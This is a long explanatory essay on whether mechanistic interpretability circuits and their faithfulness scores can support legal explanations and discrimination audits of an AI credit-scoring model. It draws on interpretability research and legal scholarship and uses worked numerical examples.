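The explanation lacks what scholars usually call a justification, though they define the word differently. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) defines it as an explanation together with an account of why the decision is right and just. Under the first definition, the bank could justify a refusal with good reasons that its model never used. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not let the bank give applicants such an account, so it needs both a true description of the computation and a defence of that computation.

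Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that the form of an explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom. A supervisor who asks whether the bank should use the model at all would then need a different document from an applicant who asks about one refusal. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) takes a similar view of credit scoring, arguing that explanations should cover the social, legal and procedural context, and that an account of weights and formulas may even deceive. According to the paper, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions. The paper concedes that critics sometimes call this kind of legal interpretation "creative".

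According to Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, people mostly use intuition to judge a model from a description of it. They discuss a well-known model that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare and had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got more intensive treatment. Anyone who knew a little medicine could see that it would be dangerous to treat them as low-risk, but the description of the model did not include that medical knowledge. Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even an expert might not have known what to think.

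People can also accept an explanation too easily because it seems intuitive. Another famous model distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background of the photograph, and people readily accept the explanation that wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the explanation would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

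They therefore separate two problems. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand its rules, and nonintuitive if they can understand the rules but not why those rules should work. Circuit explanations address inscrutability. Suppose patching showed that a loan model relied on the number of commas in an applicant's covering letter, and suppose that number predicted repayment well. The bank would have a complete explanation of the model's computation, but it would not know why commas predict repayment or whether it should base loan decisions on them.

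Technical wording can hide the gap between explaining a computation and certifying a decision. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging claims in the field, warns that researchers find heads that affect an output, name them after an apparent function, and soon write that the model "computes" something, although each step needs its own evidence. In a compliance file, the wording could easily go further, from "these heads carry the credit score" to "the model decides on creditworthiness" and then to "the decision has a sound basis", even though the patching results support very little of that last claim.

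Some objections to a decision concern how a prediction is used rather than the model that produced it. Selbst and Barocas imagine a predatory lender that uses an ordinary prediction of default to find people in underserved communities who will accept excessive interest rates. A responsible lender could use the same prediction to set fair rates, and an auditor could tell which lender is behaving badly without looking inside the model.

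Their alternative is to document what the developers wanted the model to achieve, which options they rejected and why, and how staff use its output. Annex IV already requires some of this, particularly under point 2. But developers write this documentation themselves, and they may make their choices look better than they were.

### What a mechanism can expose

Selbst and Barocas still think explanation is necessary. They quote the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who observes that people cannot discuss whether a model's grounds are acceptable without knowing what they are. This is the best argument for putting circuits in a compliance file. A circuit might reveal that a model uses a forbidden attribute or a stand-in for one, disprove the reason a provider gives, or give an applicant something to contest.

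Circuit explanations are most promising for testing whether a model uses a forbidden attribute. If an auditor copies the internal value that marks group B applicants into the run for a group A applicant, and the decision changes from "approved" to "denied", that is strong evidence that the model uses group membership. Finding the information inside the model is much weaker evidence, because a language model might be able to infer ethnicity from a surname and never use it in lending. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, say that a pattern of internal values represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it.

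Failing to find a circuit proves less than finding one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives the example of researchers who examine 30% of a model's computations and report no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. The review recommends limiting the claim to what was searched, for example by reporting that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. A bank that reports "no ethnicity circuit" should qualify its claim in the same way.

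Kroll and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a lender prove a narrower claim, that its decision rule does not take race or gender as an input, while keeping the rule secret. Explaining a computation and certifying something about it are therefore separate tasks, and a lender can do either without the other. Such a proof would not rule out other inputs that act as proxies for race or gender.

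Whether an input is a stand-in for group membership depends on the population. In Norwick, group B makes up 49.2% of approved applicants and 51.2% of refused ones, so the outcome of the income test barely helps predict an applicant's group. In Sutley, the figures are 37.5% and 61.5%. The same heads read the same kind of number in both towns, but income is a partial stand-in only in Sutley. A stand-in can also have a legitimate use. Kroll and colleagues note that a postcode may indicate race and also differences in local policy that a lender has good reason to consider.

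Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Westreich, an epidemiologist, imagine a hiring model that relies on musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a protected group. They propose presuming that the model is really detecting the group if the employer cannot explain why taste should predict performance. Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown third factor might influence both taste and performance. A circuit explanation would not resolve this dispute, since both sides already accept that the model uses musical taste.

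Disproving a stated reason takes less evidence than confirming one. If a bank tells its supervisor that only income matters, a single application in which changing the postcode changes the decision refutes that claim. An auditor can often find one by editing postcodes and rerunning the model, without access to the weights. Patching probably adds most to this kind of test when the model combines several inputs into something that is not on the form, such as a guess at ethnicity from surname and postcode. But a false reason does not show that a refusal was wrong, because the applicant may still be a poor credit risk.

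The model's output may not be the bank's final decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that circuit explanations cover models, whereas people deal with whole systems. In an example from Selbst and Barocas, one lender automatically refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. The lender would refuse an applicant at 55%, but the credit union would have a loan officer review the application, even though the computation was the same.

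An explanation helps an applicant contest a decision most when the applicant disputes a fact. Someone who earns €31,000 and learns that the model used €29,000 can ask the bank to correct it. Someone who does earn €29,000 has to challenge the threshold, which requires knowing how it affects other people. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* similarly distinguishes contesting one decision from justifying the use of a model for a whole population. Selbst and Barocas add that telling people how to get a better result takes the rule for granted and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the applicants.

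### Direct and indirect discrimination

A circuit's value as evidence in a discrimination case depends on the kind of discrimination. Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is still lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The rough American equivalents are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

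Circuits are most relevant to direct discrimination, because patching can show what made the difference in one person's case. They help less where intent also matters legally. Kroll and colleagues describe "masking", in which a prejudiced decision-maker deliberately skews the training data or chooses proxy variables so that the discrimination looks accidental. A careless developer could end up with the same weights, so an investigator would need emails and witnesses to tell the two apart.

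Kroll and colleagues argue that taking a protected characteristic into account can sometimes make a model's outcomes fairer, although the law often presumes that it is harmful. An auditor who finds a circuit that uses such a characteristic has therefore raised a legal question, and should not try to settle it in the circuit's caption.

Sutley would be a case of possible indirect discrimination. The rule is neutral. Kroll and colleagues point out that reviewers can examine nondiscrimination only across individuals, so the evidence of disadvantage is the count of approvals. The bank would then have to justify the rule, partly by showing that a less harmful rule would not serve the same purpose. Suppose it could also count two years of paid rent, and that this would raise group B's approval rate from 36% to 48% without changing group A's rate or causing more defaults. The ratio of the groups'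 approval rates would rise to 0.80, and the bank would struggle to show that the income-only rule is necessary. The existing model's circuit contains no information about this untried rule.

Selbst and Barocas imagine a trial in which Black applicants sue a lender whose model uses social media data, after journalists find racial disparities in its decisions. They assume that the judge accepts disparate impact as a ground for a claim under American credit law. Asked why social media activity should predict repayment, the engineer can only point to a correlation in the data. If the law required an intuitive link, the lender would lose. With good documentation, the engineer might instead show that the team had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including it reduced the disparity. Selbst and Barocas do not claim that this would be enough to win, but it would give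 the court relevant evidence. A diagram of the final model could not supply that evidence, because it comes from comparing two models.

Unfairness can also arise without any suspicious component. Kroll and colleagues note that if a company has hired few women, its data about women may be less reliable. A hiring model could then process every application the same way and still make more mistakes about women. An auditor would find this by comparing error rates for men and women.

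### Eight requirements for a mechanistic audit

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out eight requirements to be met before regulators could rely on this kind of evidence. Domain experts first define the safety properties to check, and technical auditors then locate and validate the relevant circuits. The auditors' explanations must then be translated into the experts' concepts, with estimates of coverage. If someone corrects the model, the auditors must verify that the correction lasts and check for side effects.

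For the loan model, a credit lawyer might define the property as "an applicant's ethnicity never changes the outcome". The auditors would look for circuits that carry information about ethnicity to the output, and would have to explain them in terms the lawyer could use, such as "surname" or "place of birth". If the bank then retrained the model to remove the effect, the auditors would check that it did not return after the next update and that the model had not started using postcodes instead.

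According to the paper, current methods fail two of the requirements. They cannot locate circuits automatically at scale or translate them faithfully into domain concepts with a figure for coverage. These gaps are serious because a bank's lawyers and loan officers would depend on the translation.

Requiring experts to define the property supplies the outside standard that a circuit lacks, but this works only for properties of the model itself. "The bank's approvals do not put group B at a disadvantage" is roughly true in Norwick and false in Sutley, even though the model's weights are the same in both places, so there is no circuit for it that an auditor could find. According to the workshop paper, behavioural tests alone cannot provide the safety guarantees regulators want. That may be right for some properties, but even *Position* (2026), a critique of behavioural tests, accepts that they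 are often adequate for demographic bias.

Coverage also needs a definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term for the share of a model's computations that researchers have examined, while *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* uses it for the share of test cases in which a claim holds. The latter gives the example of an attention head whose supposed main role accounted for 76.9% of a selected set of prompts, leaving the rest unexplained.

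A high coverage figure can hide poor coverage of one group. Suppose an auditor traces 1,000 loan applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and the bank's explanation holds for 900 of them. The bank could truthfully report 90% coverage. But if all 100 exceptions were in group B, the explanation would hold for every applicant in group A and only half of those in group B.

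## How the faithfulness of a circuit is scored

A compliance file may include a circuit's score for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the model's computation. Researchers have no complete account of that computation to compare the explanation with, so they measure faithfulness indirectly, by switching off parts of the model and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and F1

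Let *F*(M) be the full model's average logit difference, *F*(C) the average when only the circuit works normally, and *F*(M∖C) the average when everything except the circuit does. Then:

- Sufficiency = *F*(C) / *F*(M)
- Comprehensiveness = 1 − *F*(M∖C) / *F*(M)
- F1 = 2 × sufficiency × comprehensiveness / (sufficiency + comprehensiveness)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it lies closer to the lower of them than an ordinary average would.

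Suppose the bank's model gives "denied" an average lead of 4.0 logits. The lead is 3.6 with only the fourteen heads working and 3.0 with those heads switched off. The circuit has a sufficiency of 90%, a comprehensiveness of 25% and an F1 of 39%.

A circuit scores high on sufficiency if it can do the task alone, even if the model could do the task without it. It scores high on comprehensiveness if removing it does damage, even if its heads are necessary for everything the model writes. F1 doesn't show which of the two scores is low, since a circuit with 39% on both would get the same F1. None of the three measures includes a penalty for size, so a "circuit" consisting of the whole model would score 100% on all three, provided that switching everything off left no preference.

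The first two names come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language systems that highlight the passages behind their predictions. On Salesforce's *ERASER* page, comprehensiveness is how much a prediction changes when the highlighted text is removed from the model's input. The scores are harder to interpret for circuits than for text because deleting heads, unlike deleting words, changes the model itself, and the remaining heads may start to behave differently.

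### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three older criteria for their circuit of 26 heads. They measured faithfulness as the distance |*F*(M) − *F*(C)|, so lower is better. The circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which gives the figure of 87%. They also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the eight backup heads, the two heads that push against the right answer and three others. Its distance was 0.1, so judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is better.

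Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer, each is perfectly faithful alone, but an explanation that names only one misses half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit C and the model M to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every set of heads K within the circuit, |*F*(C∖K) − *F*(M∖K)| should be small. In the example, if K is the whole named circuit, nothing remains of C, but the model still answers correctly through the other circuit, so the difference is large.

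"Interpretability in the Wild" tests whether a 26-head circuit is complete by removing the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model, then measuring the gap between their logit differences. The circuit contains about 67 million such sets, so the paper tests only a sample. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search that picked heads one at a time to widen the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference. The intact circuit also reproduces 87% of that logit difference, so a provider could truthfully describe it as 87% faithful or as up to 87% incomplete.

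Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary heads. A head *v* passes if there is some set K of other heads such that, once K is removed, also removing *v* clearly changes the circuit's performance. Every head passed, though the one with the smallest effect changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The word "completeness" has since acquired other meanings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), it is the share of the behaviour that remains when the circuit is removed, so a perfect circuit scores 0. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* also uses it for whether the named heads perform their stated function on prompts that were not used to select them. Without a definition, a completeness score of 0.05 in a compliance file could be excellent or terrible.

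### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and newer scores

Sufficiency has a further weakness if the model leans towards one answer whatever the input. Suppose the bank's model still prefers "denied" by 2.0 logits with every head switched off. A circuit that did nothing would then score 2.0 / 4.0, or 50%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, correct for this by subtracting the score of the empty circuit, ∅:

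*f* = (*F*(C) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(M) − *F*(∅))

The bank's fourteen heads would get (3.6 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 2.0), or 80% instead of 90%.

Mueller and colleagues also noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted to find the parts that help a model do a task, and others wanted every part that affects the task, including harmful ones. The benchmark has a score for each aim. Each circuit-finding method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and the researchers plot *f* against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR), used for the first aim, is the area under that curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD), used for the second, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best.

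*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition that used the benchmark, suggests using CMD when the goal is to explain a model's full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. That goal is closer to an auditor's purpose. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the answer, because including them lowers *f*.

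Both scores evaluate a method across circuits of many sizes. A bank that reports "CMD 0.03" is therefore reporting how well its tool performed overall and has not shown how faithful the circuit in its file is. The benchmark does include a useful control, which is to rank the connections at random. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, this gave a CMD of 0.75, compared with 0.02 for patching each connection in turn.

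A circuit can also score above 100%. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the logit difference in favor of the right answer on one kind of prompt was 0.89 for the circuit of 189 heads, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. Presumably some of the omitted heads reduce this difference. A circuit that overshoots by this much does not behave like the model, but capping the score at 100% would make it look perfect.

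*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) added two scores based on removal. "Kill" resembles comprehensiveness, but measures the damage relative to removing every candidate head. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. On a Qwen model, one method matched the best kill score on four of five tasks but had a negative net score on three, which means that removing its circuits hurt other tasks more, on average, than the intended one. The paper also compared two series of circuits, one that worked from the smallest sizes and one that did nothing until it reached about 1% of the model and then overshot. The second series scored higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94), but the first scored higher on the paper's own summary, which gives small circuits more weight (0.76 to 0.59), so a provider free to choose the summary could choose which series ranked higher.

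These scores are averages, but an auditor of a loan model will care most about its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, split the test sentences by whether GPT-2 small had answered correctly. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.956 on a ratio like *f* and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right. On those the model got wrong, the circuit reproduced only 15.2% of its answers and chose the right name in the other 84.8%, so it overstated the model's accuracy.

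Zhang and colleagues restored 63 omitted combinations of a head and a position in the sentence, which raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads were responding to the object that John hands over. When the researchers replaced the information from that object with what these heads would have received from the word "snack", the right name returned in 107 of 137 cases. In a loan model, the equivalent would be an irrelevant word in the application that changes the decision. An audit should find such an effect, but a circuit with a high average score can leave it out.

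A faithfulness report should give the circuit's agreement with the model separately for the model's right and wrong answers, and count an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer. It should also state the number of prompts of each kind, the size of the circuit and the ablation method. The ablation method matters because *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that scores often shift considerably with it.

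### Six heads and fifty sentences

In a master's thesis, Mahale scored the six heads with the largest patching effects for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and F1. The 50 prompts combined 25 pairs of names with two templates, one about giving a drink at a store and one about handing over a flower in a park. For comparison, Mahale also scored heads selected by their attention patterns and six heads drawn at random.

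| Basis for choosing the heads | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Attention pattern | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Random draw | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

The paper emphasises that the circuit's F1 is 75% better than that of the attention-based heads, but it is only 0.4 percentage points higher than that of the random heads. The circuit also scores lowest on comprehensiveness, which means that removing six random heads did more damage than removing the six identified as most important. An auditor who saw only the first row of the table would have no reason to suspect either weakness.

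The paper gives no spread for the random heads, and there are about 11 billion ways to draw six heads from 144, so the 0.4 points could easily be luck. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. That is a much better comparison to ask a provider for.

Mahale calculates the sufficiency score of 100% with a different formula from the one above, adding up the six heads' individual patching contributions and dividing by the clean logit difference. Nobody ran the six heads alone. Mahale also attributes 61.4% of the logit difference to the same heads, but that percentage has a different denominator, the 6.89 logits between the clean and corrupted runs. It amounts to about 4.2 logits, which is 126% of the clean difference of 3.36. Capping that ratio at 100% would give the reported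 sufficiency score.

The cap is an inference from the paper's figures, since the paper does not mention one. Across prompts, sufficiency had a standard deviation of 0.0, compared with 17.3 percentage points for comprehensiveness, which is hard to explain if nothing limited the ratio.

A cap would also have hidden some of the circuit's advantage. If both sufficiency scores used the full gap as their denominator, F1 would be about 32% for the circuit and about 25% for the random heads, assuming the cap did not affect the random heads' score. The random result still looks odd. According to the paper, the other 138 heads account for the remaining 38.6%, so six random heads should account for about 4% of the gap on average. Their sufficiency of 46.7% corresponds to about 23% of the gap, so the draw may have included one of the strongest heads, but the paper does not list the heads drawn.

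Finding out what six heads can do alone requires running them alone, because their individual contributions cannot safely be added up. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the joint effect of several heads includes interactions that no single-head measurement can detect. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the other 118 heads push towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone.

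The model answered all 50 prompts correctly, so these prompts cannot be used to test whether the circuit accounts for the model's errors. Mahale acknowledges testing only one task on one small model, and using the same six heads for every prompt even though the important heads may vary from prompt to prompt.

### Backup components

Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup components, like the heads that compensated when Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and measured this compensation. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68.

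To check that these backup heads were doing the repair, Gong and colleagues held them at their normal outputs while removing the name movers, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. Removing heads therefore changes what the backup heads do, so a circuit that describes the undisturbed model well can fail to describe it during the test.

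A head's measured effect can depend heavily on the direction of the test. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored head 9.9's clean output in a corrupted run, which added 2.58 logits, more than for any other head. When they put its corrupted output into a clean run, the loss was only 0.29 logits, and the head ranked twelfth. Their corrupted sentences contained three unrelated names. The two directions agree much better when the experimenter only swaps the names, as Mahale did, so a file needs to state both the direction and the corrupted prompt.

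Comprehensiveness can be low even without backups, because the model might always use several routes at once or the named heads might never have mattered much. To distinguish backups from irrelevant heads, Gong and colleagues measure each remaining head's importance before and after removing the main ones. A backup becomes more important after the removal. Mahale's experiment did not include this comparison, although three of the six heads are the name movers whose backups Wang and colleagues had already documented.

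A circuit can show high sufficiency when an auditor runs it alone and still have low comprehensiveness. In that case, the sentence "the model decided because of these heads" is incomplete. Most readers would take it to mean that the decision would have been different without these heads, and the low comprehensiveness is evidence against that. Similarly, a manager may sign a refusal letter that a deputy would have signed in the manager's absence, so the applicant would have been refused either way. An accurate caption for the invented figures in the bank example would state that the fourteen heads can produce most of the preference for "denied" and that the model keeps three quarters of that preference without them.

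If the bank found that three heads carried the applicant's postcode to the decision and switched them off, other heads might start carrying it instead. The problem would look solved on the original diagram, and only a new test of the altered model could reveal that the postcode still influenced the decision.

Comprehensiveness also varies from prompt to prompt. In Mahale's results, it was below 15% for 34% of the prompts and above 25% for 36%. Head 10.10, which is not among the circuit's six heads, was a top contributor in 82% of the low-scoring cases, but adding it to the circuit lowered F1 to 34.4%. If sufficiency stayed at 100%, comprehensiveness must have fallen to about 21%, which would mean that removing seven heads did slightly less damage than removing six.

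The model's confidence does not help identify the poorly explained cases, because its correlation with comprehensiveness was almost zero (*r* = 0.009). A bank therefore shouldn't assume that a confident refusal comes with a fuller explanation, although 50 easy prompts are weak evidence for a general rule. Mahale recommends reporting comprehensiveness with each explanation, and warns that users could become overconfident if they aren't told how incomplete the explanations are.

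### Form and truth in written explanations

The 99% "quality" that Mahale reports for machine-written sentences comes from a separate test on 30 prompts. Each sentence gets up to one point for each of five features: naming specific heads, including attention percentages, stating the prediction, naming the indirect object (Mary) and naming the subject (John). The model was right every time, so the prediction and the indirect object are the same word, and "Mary" can earn two points. Fixed templates scored 60% because they left out the percentages and the subject's name.

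None of the five points depends on whether the sentence describes the mechanism correctly. This invented explanation would score 100%, although L9H9 does not count letters: "GPT-2 predicts 'Mary' because L9H9, which gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John 7.0%, counts the letters in each name." A bank that put "explanation quality: 99%" in its compliance file would be telling the supervisor only that the sentences contain the expected items.

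Labels need checking too. Mahale's table calls head 10.0 a backup name mover and cites Wang and colleagues as the basis for its labels, but they classified it as one of the three main name movers. A language model that turned this table into prose could repeat the mistake without losing points.

A description can be tested. Wang and colleagues tested the label "name mover" by calculating what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For all three heads with that label, the name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test could have proved the label wrong, and an auditor with the weights could repeat it.

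*Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) tests the explanations a model writes of its own answers. In the paper's example, a model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film *Persona*. The researchers decode the model's internal values at chosen points and check whether the decoded values support the step about Bergman.

The same kind of check could in principle apply to a sentence about a loan, such as "the model treated the credit score as low". But Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture the model's complete reasoning, and that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness for such explanations. The result also depends on the rule for combining the checks. If the internal values support the explanation at one point and contradict it at three, the explanation passes under the most lenient rule, which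 requires one match, but fails under the strictest, which requires four.

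## Whether circuit explanations survive repetition and stress tests

A second auditor who traced the bank's loan model from scratch might find a different set of heads, or find the same fourteen and score them differently. Researchers have repeated such analyses, mostly on small models, and the results have changed often enough that an auditor should treat one diagram with one score as a single measurement.

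### One circuit, many scores

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders took circuits that other researchers had published and changed only the method of measuring them. Their paper, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, lists six choices that an experimenter makes in an ablation test:

- the size of the parts, such as layers, heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate whole parts or only the connections between them
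- the replacement value, such as zero, an average or the value from another prompt
- the positions in the text at which to ablate
- whether to destroy information in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their Mary and John circuit, which they measured by mean-ablating whole heads at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. This is arguably the fairer test, because Wang's group had described the circuit as a set of connections. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did replacing a head's output with its value from another sentence. Some combinations of these methods produced scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave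 the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

The score also depends on whether the logits are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the bank's model favours "denied" by 4.0 logits for one applicant and 0.1 for another, and the circuit alone favours it by 3.2 and 0.5. Averaging the logits first gives 1.85 / 2.05, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each applicant gives 80% and 500%, which average 290%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logits first, and averaging percentages instead gives their circuit substantially higher scores.

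Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between sentences, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. An applicant who contests a refusal is asking about one prompt, so an average is weak evidence about that case.

Miller and his co-authors also tested tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. One of them calculates what share of the letters in a string are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every string. Replacing that information with its value from another string changes nothing, which would leave the connection out of the circuit, but setting it to zero breaks the program, which would include it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* concludes that the ablation method partly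 defines the task. If the bank replaces values with averages over other loan applications, its circuit will leave out whatever the model does identically for every applicant, such as recognising that the next word should be a decision.

### One behaviour, many circuits

These disagreements matter more because searches do not always lead to the same circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

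Running every possible part of the network by itself revealed 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. Searching in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to places where the network might be carrying them out, produced 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

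The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow these to one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer competing explanations.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks differ drastically from language models but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

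Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If the bank only wants to predict its model's outputs, any circuit that predicts them is sufficient. But a caption that describes how the model reached "denied" is a claim about a particular mechanism, and a perfect score does not show that the bank has identified the right one.

A later paper from the same group, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), gives a minimal example that is easy to apply to loans. Suppose heads A and B both detect a low credit score, and the model writes "denied" if either does. A diagram with A, B or both reproduces every decision, as with the two identical circuits in the completeness example. Choosing the smallest diagram still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

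An extra intervention on each head distinguishes the diagrams. The auditor takes an application with a credit score of 780 and forces head A to signal a low score. The model writes "denied", but the diagram with only head B predicts "approved", which rules that diagram out. Forcing head B rules out the diagram with only head A in the same way, which leaves the diagram with both heads. In a real language model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

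### Running the search again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much language model circuits change across repeated automated searches. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights. Their search tools estimate how much each connection affects the model's answer, combine the estimates over many prompts and keep the most important connections.

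To imitate a second auditor with slightly different data, the researchers used a standard statistical method called bootstrapping. They drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, and each draw could repeat some prompts and omit others. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared connections.

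When the original prompts were redrawn by bootstrapping, the index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks, which is equivalent to two fourteen-part circuits sharing about ten parts. The average was higher when the prompts were reworded (0.799) or a fresh set was generated (0.790). Surprisingly, fresh prompts changed the circuits less than redrawing the old ones did. This may be partly because a bootstrapped set contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so the search has fewer distinct prompts to use. The Llama circuits were less stable than those in GPT-2 small, which is a discouraging sign for larger models.

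Changing the settings could have a much bigger effect. One task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections. Another group, which combined the tool's estimates differently and used different replacement values, produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, giving an index of 0.086. Yet they disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 19% and 20% of the prompts. An auditor who compared only these rates would have thought that the second search confirmed the first.

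Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the connections in GPT-2 small exactly, a connection's effect still varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With the usual approximations, the variation was larger than the average effect. A small change in the prompts can therefore push a connection above or below the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

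The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrapped sets. Two circuits of fourteen parts each would have to share at least thirteen to exceed that threshold. The study covers one family of search tools and three simple tasks. It also counts every connection equally, so a circuit may have a stable core even when other connections change. Instability does not prove that several circuits are equally correct, because some of it might disappear with more prompts or better estimates.

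### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking neural network explanations in a similar way, by running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights to see whether it still produces an explanation.

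The paper demonstrates this with probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal values. Probes on every layer of BERT, a Google language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information is in the words of the review, and random layers preserve it. These experiments did not test circuits, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and other studies have produced circuit-like explanations of random networks too.

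The bank could apply the same check to its circuit by running its search on 20 copies of the loan model with random weights and comparing the best score from each with the real model's score. If the real model were no different from the copies, it would score highest only once in 21 times, or 4.8%. The paper acknowledges that this is a minimal test, but if the file omits it, a reader can't tell whether the tool would have found a "circuit" in any model, even one with random weights.

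Causal abstraction looks like a more demanding test. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm and pairs its steps with parts of the network's internal values, using an alignment map, a function that translates between the two. The researcher then changes a step and its paired values together. If the network's answers keep matching the algorithm's, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

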